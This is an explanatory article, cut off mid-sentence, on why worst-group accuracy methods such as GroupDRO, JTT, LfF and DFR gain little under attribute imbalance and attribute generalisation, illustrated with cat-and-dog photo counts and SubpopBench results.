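# Why methods for worst-group accuracy gain little under attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation

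## What are attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation?

Attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation are two ways in which a classifier's training data can differ from the data it is later tested on. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "healthy" or "ill" for a chest X-ray. Attributes are properties of an input other than its class, such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient. Under attribute imbalance, some attribute values are much rarer than others in the training data but not in the test data. Under attribute generalisation, the test data contain attribute values, or pairings of an attribute value with a class, that never occur in training.

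Attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation are kinds of subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups in the data change between training and test. Two other kinds, spurious correlation and class imbalance, have been studied for longer. In spurious correlation, an attribute predicts the class in training but not at test, and in class imbalance, some classes are much rarer than others in training but not at test. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines all four in one framework and uses it to sort the 12 datasets in SubpopBench, its benchmark of 20 training methods. The methods clearly improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but improved it little under attribute imbalance and almost not at all under attribute generalisation.

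### Groups and the worst group

A group, or subpopulation, is the set of examples that share a class $y$ and an attribute value $a$. Two classes and two attribute values make four groups. Imagine 1,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, some taken indoors and some outdoors. Four counts describe the collection, always in the order cat-indoor, cat-outdoor, dog-indoor, dog-outdoor, so that a balanced collection is 250/250/250/250. (MetaShift, one of the SubpopBench datasets, poses nearly this task with 2,276 training photographs, in which cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors.)

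Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$. The training and test data are then two mixtures of the same groups:

$$P_{\text{train}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad P_{\text{test}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g,$$

where the shares $\alpha_g$ and the shares $\beta_g$ each sum to one. Only the shares move. Outdoor cats look the same at test as they did in training; there are just more or fewer of them. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, make the same assumption in a more general form: the distribution over attributes changes, while the process that turns attributes into images stays fixed.

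Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples, and so weights each group by its share. A group of 450 photographs counts nine times as much as a group of 50. A model can do badly on the small group and still look good on average, which is why researchers in this field report accuracy by group. With $n_g$ test examples in group $g$, true labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$,

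$$\mathrm{acc}_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i=y_i\},\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g \mathrm{acc}_g,\qquad \text{adjusted accuracy}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g \mathrm{acc}_g,$$

where $|G|$ is the number of groups. Suppose a model gets 98%, 60%, 70% and 96% of the four groups right, and the groups occur in the proportions 450/50/50/450. Its average accuracy is 93.8%, its adjusted accuracy 81% and its worst-group accuracy 60%. Gaps of this size do occur. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds to make the Waterbirds dataset, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. A standard network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

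Papers differ in how they compute worst-group performance. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), for instance, takes the worst of four groups for each attribute and reports the average across attributes. The minimum over all the groups at once can only be lower than or equal to that average, so two "worst-group" figures for the same model may differ.

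A developer usually does not know the test shares $\beta$ in advance. The standard objective, which Yang and colleagues take over from Sagawa and colleagues, is to pick the model $f$ whose loss $\ell$ is smallest under the least favourable shares:

$$f^*=\arg\min_f\ \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}[\ell(y,f(x))]=\arg\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(y,f(x))].$$

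The second equality holds because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. This average cannot exceed the largest of those losses, and a test set made up entirely of the worst group has exactly that loss. For the model above, the least favourable test set consists of 1,000 outdoor cats.

In practice, the expectation over $P_g$ is an average over the training examples in group $g$. This average is noisy for a group of 50 examples and undefined for an empty group. The minimax objective can therefore protect a rare group, but it cannot include the loss of a group with no training examples.

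### The four shifts in 1,000 photographs

Let the test set be balanced, and let only the training collection change.

In the example of spurious correlation, 450 cats are photographed indoors and 50 outdoors, while 50 dogs are photographed indoors and 450 outdoors. Each animal and each setting appears in 500 photographs, so none is rare on its own. But the setting matches the animal so often that a model can reach 90% accuracy in training just by detecting whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors.

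In the attribute imbalance case, the collection has 450 indoor cats, 50 outdoor cats, 450 indoor dogs and 50 outdoor dogs. The classes are still equal in size, but only a tenth of the photographs were taken outdoors. The setting doesn't help predict the class, because cats and dogs are equally likely to be outdoors. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) makes the same distinction in its definitions, where the underrepresented attribute need not reliably predict the label.

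In an example of class imbalance, the collection has 450 cats indoors, 450 cats outdoors, 50 dogs indoors and 50 dogs outdoors. Cats outnumber dogs 900 to 100, but both settings are equally common. In an example of a missing combination, the collection has 500 cats indoors, no cats outdoors, and 250 dogs in each setting. It includes many cats and many outdoor photographs, but no photographs of cats outdoors.

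The smallest group has 50 photographs in each of the first three collections. If scarcity were the only difficulty, a method that helped with one collection should help about as much with the other two.

### Which part of the prediction each shift disturbs

Yang and colleagues explain the differences by splitting up $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given input $x$. They treat an input as made of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the class itself (the shape of a cat's head), and attributes $a$, which do not. Bayes' theorem gives $P(y\mid x)=P(x\mid y)P(y)/P(x)$. Writing $x$ as the pair $(x_{\text{core}},a)$ and applying the chain rule to the top and the bottom gives

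$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core features}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

If there are several attributes and they are independent of one another, the middle term becomes a product with one factor for each attribute. Yang and colleagues assume that the core-feature term is the same in training and at test, so any bias comes from the other two terms.

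If a photograph is too blurred for the animal itself to give any evidence of its class, the core-feature term is 1 and the attribute term reduces to $P(a\mid y)/P(a)$. Under spurious correlation, the attribute term for a cat indoors is $0.9/0.5=1.8$, so the predicted probability of "cat" is $1\times1.8\times0.5=0.9$. Under class imbalance, the attribute term is 1 and the class term is 0.9, so the predicted probability is again 0.9, wherever the photograph was taken. Both are bad predictions for a balanced test set, where the correct probability is 0.5.

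Attribute imbalance fits the attribute term less well, though Yang and colleagues assign it there too. In the pure case, it does not lower the model's confidence for underrepresented attributes, contrary to what they write. For the collection 450/50/450/50, the attribute term is $0.9/0.9=1$ indoors and $0.1/0.1=1$ outdoors. In any collection, the attribute term averages 1 over the classes when each class is weighted by its probability given the core features, whether the attribute value is rare or common. A rare setting can therefore lower the score for "cat" only by raising the score for "dog", which is a spurious correlation.

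A model from another paper, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), leads to the same conclusion. The model reduces each input to two noisy measurements, one that depends on the class and one that depends on the attribute. Pan and colleagues find the linear rule with the highest accuracy on a given training mixture, then compute its accuracy on each group. The probabilities are exact, so there is no sampling error. When both measurements are equally clear (a "separability" of 2, the setting used in the paper), balanced training gives 92.1% accuracy in every group. The last column below applies the model to the four collections.

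| Shift | Training counts | Attribute term, cat outdoors (blurred photograph) | Class term, cat | Accuracy of the best linear rule, by group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 450/50/50/450 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97 / 79 / 79 / 97 |
| Attribute imbalance | 450/50/450/50 | 1 | 0.5 | 92 / 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Class imbalance | 450/450/50/50 | 1 | 0.9 | 99 / 99 / 74 / 74 |
| Missing combination | 500/0/250/250 | 0 | 0.5 | 94 / 80 / 89 / 97 |

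Pure attribute imbalance does not make this ideal learner worse, because the best rule is the same one that balanced data would give. Pan and colleagues make the broader point that equal shares are sufficient for good results but not necessary. Of the 117,649 training mixtures on their grid, a tenth had an adjusted accuracy above 0.918, compared with 0.921 for the balanced mixture.

If attribute imbalance does harm in practice, it must be through something the ideal learner leaves out. A real network has to learn its features from a finite sample, and the imbalanced collection has 100 outdoor photographs instead of 500 to show how cats and dogs look outdoors. This would worsen the network's estimate of the core-feature term, rather than add a bias that correcting the shares could cancel.

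The missing combination makes the attribute term zero for a cat outdoors, and multiplying zero by any amount of evidence from the animal's face still gives zero. A model flexible enough to match the training probabilities exactly would therefore never call an outdoor animal a cat. The linear rule in the table still gets 80% of these cats right, because a linear rule cannot make an exception for one combination of animal and setting. A model's performance on an absent group therefore depends heavily on what kinds of rule it can learn, as well as on the training counts.

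### Two cases under one name

Yang and colleagues describe attribute generalisation as the case where attributes are "totally missing" from training. Their formula is $p_{\text{train}}(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})=0$ with $p_{\text{test}}(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})>0$. Because the probability is conditional on the class $y$, the formula covers two different problems, one where an attribute value is missing for one class and another where it is missing for all classes.

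The first is a new pairing of familiar parts. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call it compositional shift and define it by which combinations occur. Let $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}}$ be the sets of class-attribute combinations in the training and test data, and $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ the set of all combinations one could assemble from values that each occur somewhere in training. Then

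$$\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}}\not\subset\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}\quad\text{but}\quad\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}}\subset\mathcal{Z}^{\times}.$$

Their running example is Waterbirds with the waterbirds on land removed from training. The collection 500/0/250/250 has the same structure.

The second is an attribute value absent from training, as when the test set includes cats and dogs photographed under water. Wiles and colleagues call this unseen data shift and treat it as the limit of attribute imbalance, where the rare value's share of the training data falls to zero, so that $p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0$. They also require the training set to contain at least two other values of the attribute, so that a model has some chance to learn that the attribute does not matter. For a new value the attribute term is $0/0$, so the decomposition gives no prediction.

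Either case could be harder. With a new pairing, the training data include both parts, 500 cats and 250 outdoor scenes, but every outdoor animal is a dog, so the model can learn the false rule that outdoor scenes mean dogs. A new value adds no such false clue, but the training data contain no examples of it, so accuracy depends on whether the core features still work in the new setting.

Experiments can be designed to keep these cases apart. In its image-generation experiments, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) holds out a combination only if each value in it still appears in some training combination, so an unfamiliar value cannot explain a failure. New pairings are harder to separate from spurious correlation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates spurious correlation with a training set that contains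 only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Six of the nine pairings of shape and colour are missing from that set, so the example is equally a case of new pairings.

SubpopBench mixes the two cases. Only one of its three datasets for attribute generalisation, NICO++, consists of new pairings. In ImageNetBG, models train on ordinary photographs and are tested on images with substituted backgrounds. Living17 comes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), which splits each broad class into subclasses and puts different ones in training and test. For example, a model could learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. Each breed belongs to only one class, so the model cannot have seen Dalmatians paired with another class. Human annotators' loss of accuracy on the unfamiliar subclasses of Living17 was within the margin of error, while standard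 models lost more than 30% in most of the BREEDS tests. The humans had an easier task, because they chose between two classes at a time while the models chose among 13 or more. Still, the human results show that the new images contain enough information to classify them.

### Chest X-rays and penguins in autumn

Real datasets seldom have only one kind of shift. Waterbirds, the usual example of spurious correlation, also has unequal classes and unequal backgrounds. In SubpopBench, MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, is one of the closest datasets to pure attribute imbalance. The task is to predict whether an X-ray shows no disease. The attribute combines race (White, Black or Other) with gender, which gives six values and, with two classes, twelve groups. Of the 303,591 training images, the largest group has 68,575 (22.6%) and the smallest 7,846 (2.6%). The smallest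 group is rare only relative to the others, since it is larger than the whole Waterbirds training set. Attribute and class are almost unrelated. Their normalised mutual information, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), is 0.01, compared with 0.67 in Waterbirds.

Models do make more errors on such X-rays for some groups of patients than for others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models wrongly labelled patients healthy more often when they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Some of these groups are small. In the sample described in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 77% of MIMIC-CXR scans come from White patients, 19%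 from Black patients and 4% from Asian patients. But women make up 43% to 60% of that sample, depending on race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate of missed diagnoses differs by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, although the data include similar numbers of each (29,209 and 25,350). Rarity can therefore be at most part of the cause, and a method that corrects only for group size would not address the rest.

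NICO++ is the real case of unseen pairings. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, collected photographs of 80 kinds of object in ten shared contexts by searching the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass". Cats have at least 187 images in every context, but penguins have 396 in water and only 50 in autumn scenes. Yang and colleagues took 60 classes and six contexts from this project and removed from the training set every pairing with fewer than 75 images, keeping those images for validation and test. A pairing as small as penguins in autumn falls below that threshold. Autumn still appears in training with other classes, so only the pairing is new at test time. The removed pairings are ones that people seldom photograph, and the few pictures that exist are probably untypical, so a low score on them may reflect odd images as well as the lack of training examples.

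## What do algorithms for worst-group accuracy change in training?

A neural network classifies a photograph $x$ in two steps. Its representation turns the photograph into a list of numbers, the features $z(x)$, and its last layer turns the features into a score for each class, $f(x)=Wz(x)$. ERM adjusts both together to lower the average loss. The other methods in SubpopBench change how much each example counts in that average, alter the examples, add a penalty on the features, or train the last layer separately. Most of them appeared between 2016 and 2022, mainly to deal with spurious correlation, class imbalance or a change of data source.

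### Weights from group sizes

The oldest remedy multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on the size of its group. With $n$ training examples, $n_g$ of them in group $g$, and $|G|$ groups,

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad w_g=\frac{n}{|G|\,n_g}.$$

For the attribute-imbalance collection (450/50/450/50), the weights are

$$w_{\text{outdoor}}=\frac{1000}{4\times 50}=5,\qquad w_{\text{indoor}}=\frac{1000}{4\times 450}\approx 0.56.$$

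Each group now has a total weight of 250, so the 100 outdoor photographs count as much as the 900 indoor ones. Sagawa and colleagues use the plain inverse of a group's share, which gives weights of 20 and 2.2, but the ratio is still nine to one.

The formula uses only the counts, so the spurious-correlation collection (450/50/50/450) gets the same weights of 5 and 0.56. The weights cancel a false association between animal and setting in that collection, but the imbalanced collection has no such association to cancel. For the collection with a missing combination (500/0/250/250), the weight for outdoor cats would be 1,000 divided by zero, which is undefined.

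Weighting by class needs no attribute labels, but it has no effect here. There are 500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, so every weight is $1000/(2\times 500)=1$ and the method is identical to ERM.

One can also change how often each example appears instead of weighting its loss. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of doing this, each by class and by group. Resampling by group draws every example with probability $1/(|G|\,n_g)$, so in 1,000 draws each outdoor photograph appears five times on average and each indoor one 0.56 times. Subsampling by group cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which here leaves 200 of the 1,000 photographs. Subsampling wastes data, but it was faster and less sensitive to when training stopped. In a toy problem with 1,200 noise features, a model trained on resampled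 groups did well on the worst group only if training stopped early.

SubpopBench also includes several losses from research on class imbalance. SqrtReWeight uses the inverse square root of the count, so a group nine times rarer gets three times the weight. CBLoss (2019) replaces the count with an "effective number" of examples, which grows more slowly than the count. LDAM (2019) requires a wider margin between classes for rare ones, and focal loss (2017) shrinks the loss of examples that the model already classifies well. Balanced softmax, or BSoftmax (2020), builds the class counts into the predicted probability during training:

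$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{n_y\,e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

When the classes are equal in size, the counts cancel and ordinary softmax remains. The class weights also cancel on ImageNetBG and Living17, which have equal-sized classes and no attribute labels. Yang and colleagues report exactly the same scores on these datasets for ReWeight, SqrtReWeight and CBLoss as for ERM.

### Weights from losses

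A small group is not always a hard one. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, sets the weights from the losses instead. To lower the loss of the worst group, it keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with all the weights summing to one. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, each with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
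2. Raise that group's weight according to the loss on the example: $q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell(f(x),y)}$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the network's parameters $\theta$ by a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x),y)$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of the steps. Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, the loss is 1.0 on outdoor photographs and 0.2 on indoor ones, and $\eta_q$ is 0.01, the default in SubpopBench. After 100 visits to each group, an outdoor group's weight is $e^{0.01\times100\times0.8}\approx2.2$ times an indoor group's, or 0.35 against 0.15. After 500 visits the ratio would be 55, but it stops changing if training makes the losses equal. The algorithm visits all groups equally often, so it starts from the same balance as the weights of 5 and 0.56 and moves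 away from it only if some groups have higher losses than others.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, some choice of fixed weights gives the same result, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Such weights need not exist for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

GroupDRO has little effect once a network has memorised its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. With ordinary settings on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, it had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or strengthen the penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to as much as 1. They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the size of the group, because small groups tend to do worse at test than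 in training. This term is three times as large for a group of 50 as for a group of 450, so this version does respond to how rare a group is.

Fifty outdoor cats may also be a poor sample of outdoor cats in general. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends GroupDRO to allow for this. The algorithm moves each example's features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the loss at the new point to update both the group weights and the network. The largest permitted move is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group of $n_g$ examples, so it is three times as long for a group of 50 as for one of 450. On a version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds at test, the method's worst-group accuracy was two points higher than GroupDRO's.

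GroupDRO needs an attribute label for every training example. CVaR-DRO, which Duchi and Namkoong proposed in 2018, needs none, because it puts the weights on single examples:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i=1,\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The maximum is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. With $\alpha=0.05$, the method trains on the 50 photographs that currently have the highest loss. No group of 50 or more can have a higher average loss than those 50 photographs, so lowering $J_{\text{CVaR}}$ also lowers an upper bound on the worst-group loss. But this bound may be far above the actual worst-group loss. A mislabelled photograph of an indoor cat also has a high loss, and it takes weight that could have gone to a photograph of an outdoor cat.

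### Guessing which examples are hard

Just Train Twice (JTT) chooses the examples to emphasise once, and then keeps them fixed. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples that it gets wrong, the error set $E$. They then train a new model in which those examples count $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

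$$J_{\text{JTT}}=\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y).$$

This works well for spurious correlation. A first model that recognises only the setting misclassifies exactly the 50 outdoor cats and the 50 indoor dogs. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=9$, each of the four groups then counts as 450 photographs, so JTT balances the groups without using attribute labels.

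Under attribute imbalance, errors are much less informative about group membership. Suppose the first model misclassifies 10% of the indoor photographs and 20% of the outdoor ones. The error set then contains 90 indoor photographs and 20 outdoor ones. With the same $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the outdoor share of the total weight rises from 10% to only 14%.

Learning from Failure (LfF) uses the same idea but trains both networks at once. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, make one network deliberately biased by replacing the usual cross-entropy loss, $\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y$, with

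$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and $q$, a constant here, controls the bias. The gradient of this loss is $p_y^{\,q}$ times the gradient of cross-entropy. With $q=0.7$, an example that the network gets right with probability 0.95 keeps 96% of its gradient, while one at 0.1 keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from examples that it already finds easy. The second network, the one that the developer wants, weights each example by

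$$\mathcal{W}(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}+\mathrm{CE}_{\text{debiased}}}.$$

If the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the other network gives it 0.7, the weight is 0.13. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the weight is 0.77.

LfF depends on the misleading attribute being easier to learn than the class, and Nam and colleagues checked this with coloured digits. When colour nearly always matched the digit in training, accuracy at recognising the digit fell from 96% to 50% on test images in which the two were unrelated. When the task was to recognise the colour, the same match barely reduced accuracy. Under pure attribute imbalance, there is no misleading match for the biased network to learn.

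Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, derive the weights more formally. An example's ideal weight is its probability in the test data divided by its probability in the training data. To calculate it, they assume that the training data combine a majority part, in which the attribute always matches the label, with a minority part that resembles the test data. The weight then falls as a match becomes more likely. If attribute labels are missing, they can estimate that likelihood by comparing a model overfitted to the training set with one overfitted to the validation set. These assumptions describe spurious correlation, but they do not fit a collection in which both animals are mostly indoors, and they rule out kinds of test examples that cannot occur in training.

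### Mixing examples

Mixup (2018) makes new training examples by blending random pairs, labels included:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It ignores attributes. LISA, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), uses attribute labels to choose the pairs. With probability $p_{\text{sel}}$ it blends two photographs of the same class from different settings, such as an indoor cat and an outdoor cat, and keeps the label "cat". Otherwise it blends two classes from the same setting, such as an outdoor cat and an outdoor dog. The setting then stays fixed while the label varies, so the network can learn the label only from the animals.

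*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing robustness to changes in data source, reports an argument by Teney and colleagues that LISA's choice of pairs rebalances the data, and that this may contribute more to its gains than the blending. In the running example, every same-class pair contains one indoor and one outdoor photograph, so outdoor photographs make up half of the training data instead of a tenth. Weighting outdoor photographs by 5 and indoor ones by 0.56 produces the same shares.

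### Penalties on the features

Another family adds a penalty that pushes the network towards features that work in the same way for every attribute value. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM, 2019) divides the training data into environments $e$ and looks for features on which the same last layer is optimal in all of them. The usual version, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write it, is

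$$L_{\text{IRM}}=\sum_e R_e(1)+\lambda\sum_e\left(\frac{dR_e(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=1}\right)^2,$$

where $R_e(\alpha)$ is the average loss in environment $e$ after multiplying all the scores by $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if making the model more or less confident would not lower the loss in any environment.

Whether the penalty exposes a shortcut depends on the choice of environments. Suppose indoor photographs form one environment and outdoor photographs the other, and the collection has the spurious correlation, with cats in 90% of indoor photographs and 10% of outdoor ones. A model that ignores the animal and predicts "cat" with probability 0.9 indoors and 0.1 outdoors has exactly the right confidence in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The penalty would expose the shortcut only if the strength of the correlation differed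 between environments, for example if setting and animal matched in 80% of photographs from one source and 90% from another.

CORAL (2016) and MMD (2018) compare the features directly. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, CORAL matches the mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$ of the features across attribute values, with a penalty of the form

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}\rVert^2+\lVert C_{\text{in}}-C_{\text{out}}\rVert_F^2.$$

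MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) replaces this with a kernel distance, which can also detect differences beyond the mean and covariance.

In principle, matching feature distributions across settings suits attribute imbalance better than spurious correlation. If both settings contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, matched features can still separate the animals perfectly. They cannot if 90% of indoor photographs show cats but only 10% of outdoor ones do. A rare attribute, however, makes the distribution hard to estimate. Under ordinary sampling, a batch of 108 photographs, the default in SubpopBench for image networks, would contain about 11 outdoor ones, too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features well. Matching cannot be applied to a setting with no training photographs.

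### Retraining the last layer

Two-stage methods keep the representation learned by ERM. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) studied data with many rare classes and found that ordinary sampling gave the most widely useful representations and that imbalance harmed mainly the last layer. It therefore proposed classifier retraining (CRT), which trains the whole network with ERM, freezes the representation, and retrains the last layer on class-balanced samples. In the notation of *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023), CRT draws each example of class $y$ with probability $1/(K n_y)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n_y$ is the number of examples in class $y$. In the imbalanced collection, this probability is $1/(2\times500)=1/1000$ for every photograph, the same as under ordinary sampling, so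 the new last layer learns from the same 10% of outdoor scenes as the old one.

A recent successor, BS-cRT, also changes the first stage by training the representation with a loss that takes the class counts into account. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) finds that retraining the last layer on balanced classes still helps afterwards.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) balances groups instead of classes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, discard the last layer of an ERM model and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set $\hat D$ with equal groups:

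$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell(Wz(x),y)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1.$$

The last term pushes many entries of $W$ to zero, so the new layer can drop features it does not need. The set $\hat D$ comes from validation data that the network did not see in training. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the other groups. They repeat this ten times and average the fitted layers. If the validation set had 200 photographs in the imbalanced proportions, it would contain ten outdoor cats, and each fit would use only 40 photographs.

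DFR leaves the representation unchanged because of an experiment on Waterbirds. An ERM model scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were plain grey. A model trained on balanced backgrounds did only a point better on the grey images. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. DFR can give more weight to features that a network already has, but it can't add features for outdoor cats if the network never learned them.

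ProME, by Wang and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. During training, it computes the average feature vector of each class and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other's. It splits the training set at the median of this margin and applies the invariance penalty across the two halves. It then takes several saved versions of the network, fits a group-balanced last layer to each, and keeps the network and last layer with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The choice comes after refitting because a good representation can have a bad last layer. Because the median split always produces equal halves, even a perfect ranking of the imbalanced collection would give a low-margin half with 100 outdoor photographs and 400 indoor ones.

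### Which labels each method needs

A method may need attribute labels to train the network, to fit a new last layer, or only to choose between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, all seven methods they tested lost 10 to 24 points of worst-group accuracy. In the table, "tuning" means that the original recipe uses attribute labels on validation data to choose between models, or that the comparisons by Idrissi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues do so when labels are available.

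| Method | Year | What it alters directly | Attribute labels in training | Attribute labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling by class | 2000 | Example weights | No | Tuning |
| Reweighting or resampling by group | 2019–2021 versions | Example weights | Yes | Tuning |
| Focal, CBLoss, LDAM, BSoftmax | 2017–2020 | Loss on each example | No | Tuning |
| GroupDRO | 2019 | Example weights | Yes | Tuning |
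| GroupDRO extension by Jo and colleagues | 2025 | Example weights and features | Yes | Tuning |
| CVaR-DRO | 2018 | Example weights | No | Tuning |
| LfF | 2020 | Example weights | No | Tuning |
| JTT | 2021 | Example weights | No | Tuning |
| Mixup | 2018 | Training examples | No | Tuning |
| LISA | 2022 | Training examples | Yes | Tuning |
| IRM, CORAL, MMD | 2016–2019 | Features | Yes | Tuning |
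| CRT | 2019 | Last layer | No | Tuning |
| DFR | 2022 | Last layer | No | Fitting the last layer, and tuning |
| ProME | 2026 | Features and last layer | No | Fitting the last layer, and tuning |

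## How much did these algorithms gain on each kind of shift?

SubpopBench compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, covering all four shifts under one protocol. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for it. When the methods had no attribute labels, the best one raised worst-group accuracy by 34 points on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with one rare class. On the two datasets where attribute imbalance is the only shift, the best gains were 0.4 and 0.1 points.

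### How the benchmark works

For each method on each dataset, Yang and colleagues trained models with 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the step size $\eta_q$ in GroupDRO. They chose the combination that did best on validation data and used it to train models with three random seeds. The accuracies below are averages over those three runs. They tuned ERM in the same way, so gains over it can't be explained by an untuned baseline. The image models were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet (except on Living17, where they were trained from scratch), and most of the text models were pretrained BERTs.

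The benchmark tests methods with attribute labels in both the training and validation data, only in the validation data, or in neither. The main results come from the third setting, which Yang and colleagues call the hardest but most realistic. Without attribute labels, GroupDRO and the reweighting methods treat each class as a group. LISA can't choose pairs by attribute, so it becomes Mixup and gets identical scores on every dataset. IRM, CORAL and MMD can't run at all, which leaves ERM and 15 distinct alternatives.

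Without attribute labels, one cannot compute worst-group accuracy on the validation data, so Yang and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on the worst class. In a comparison of rules for when to stop training, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points lower on average than picking the best stopping point with the test data. The gap was 10.2 points on average and 30.9 on CheXpert when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy.

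### Which shift dominates each dataset

To sort the datasets, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each shift is present. For spurious correlation they used the normalised mutual information between attribute $A$ and class $Y$, and for the two kinds of imbalance the normalised entropy:

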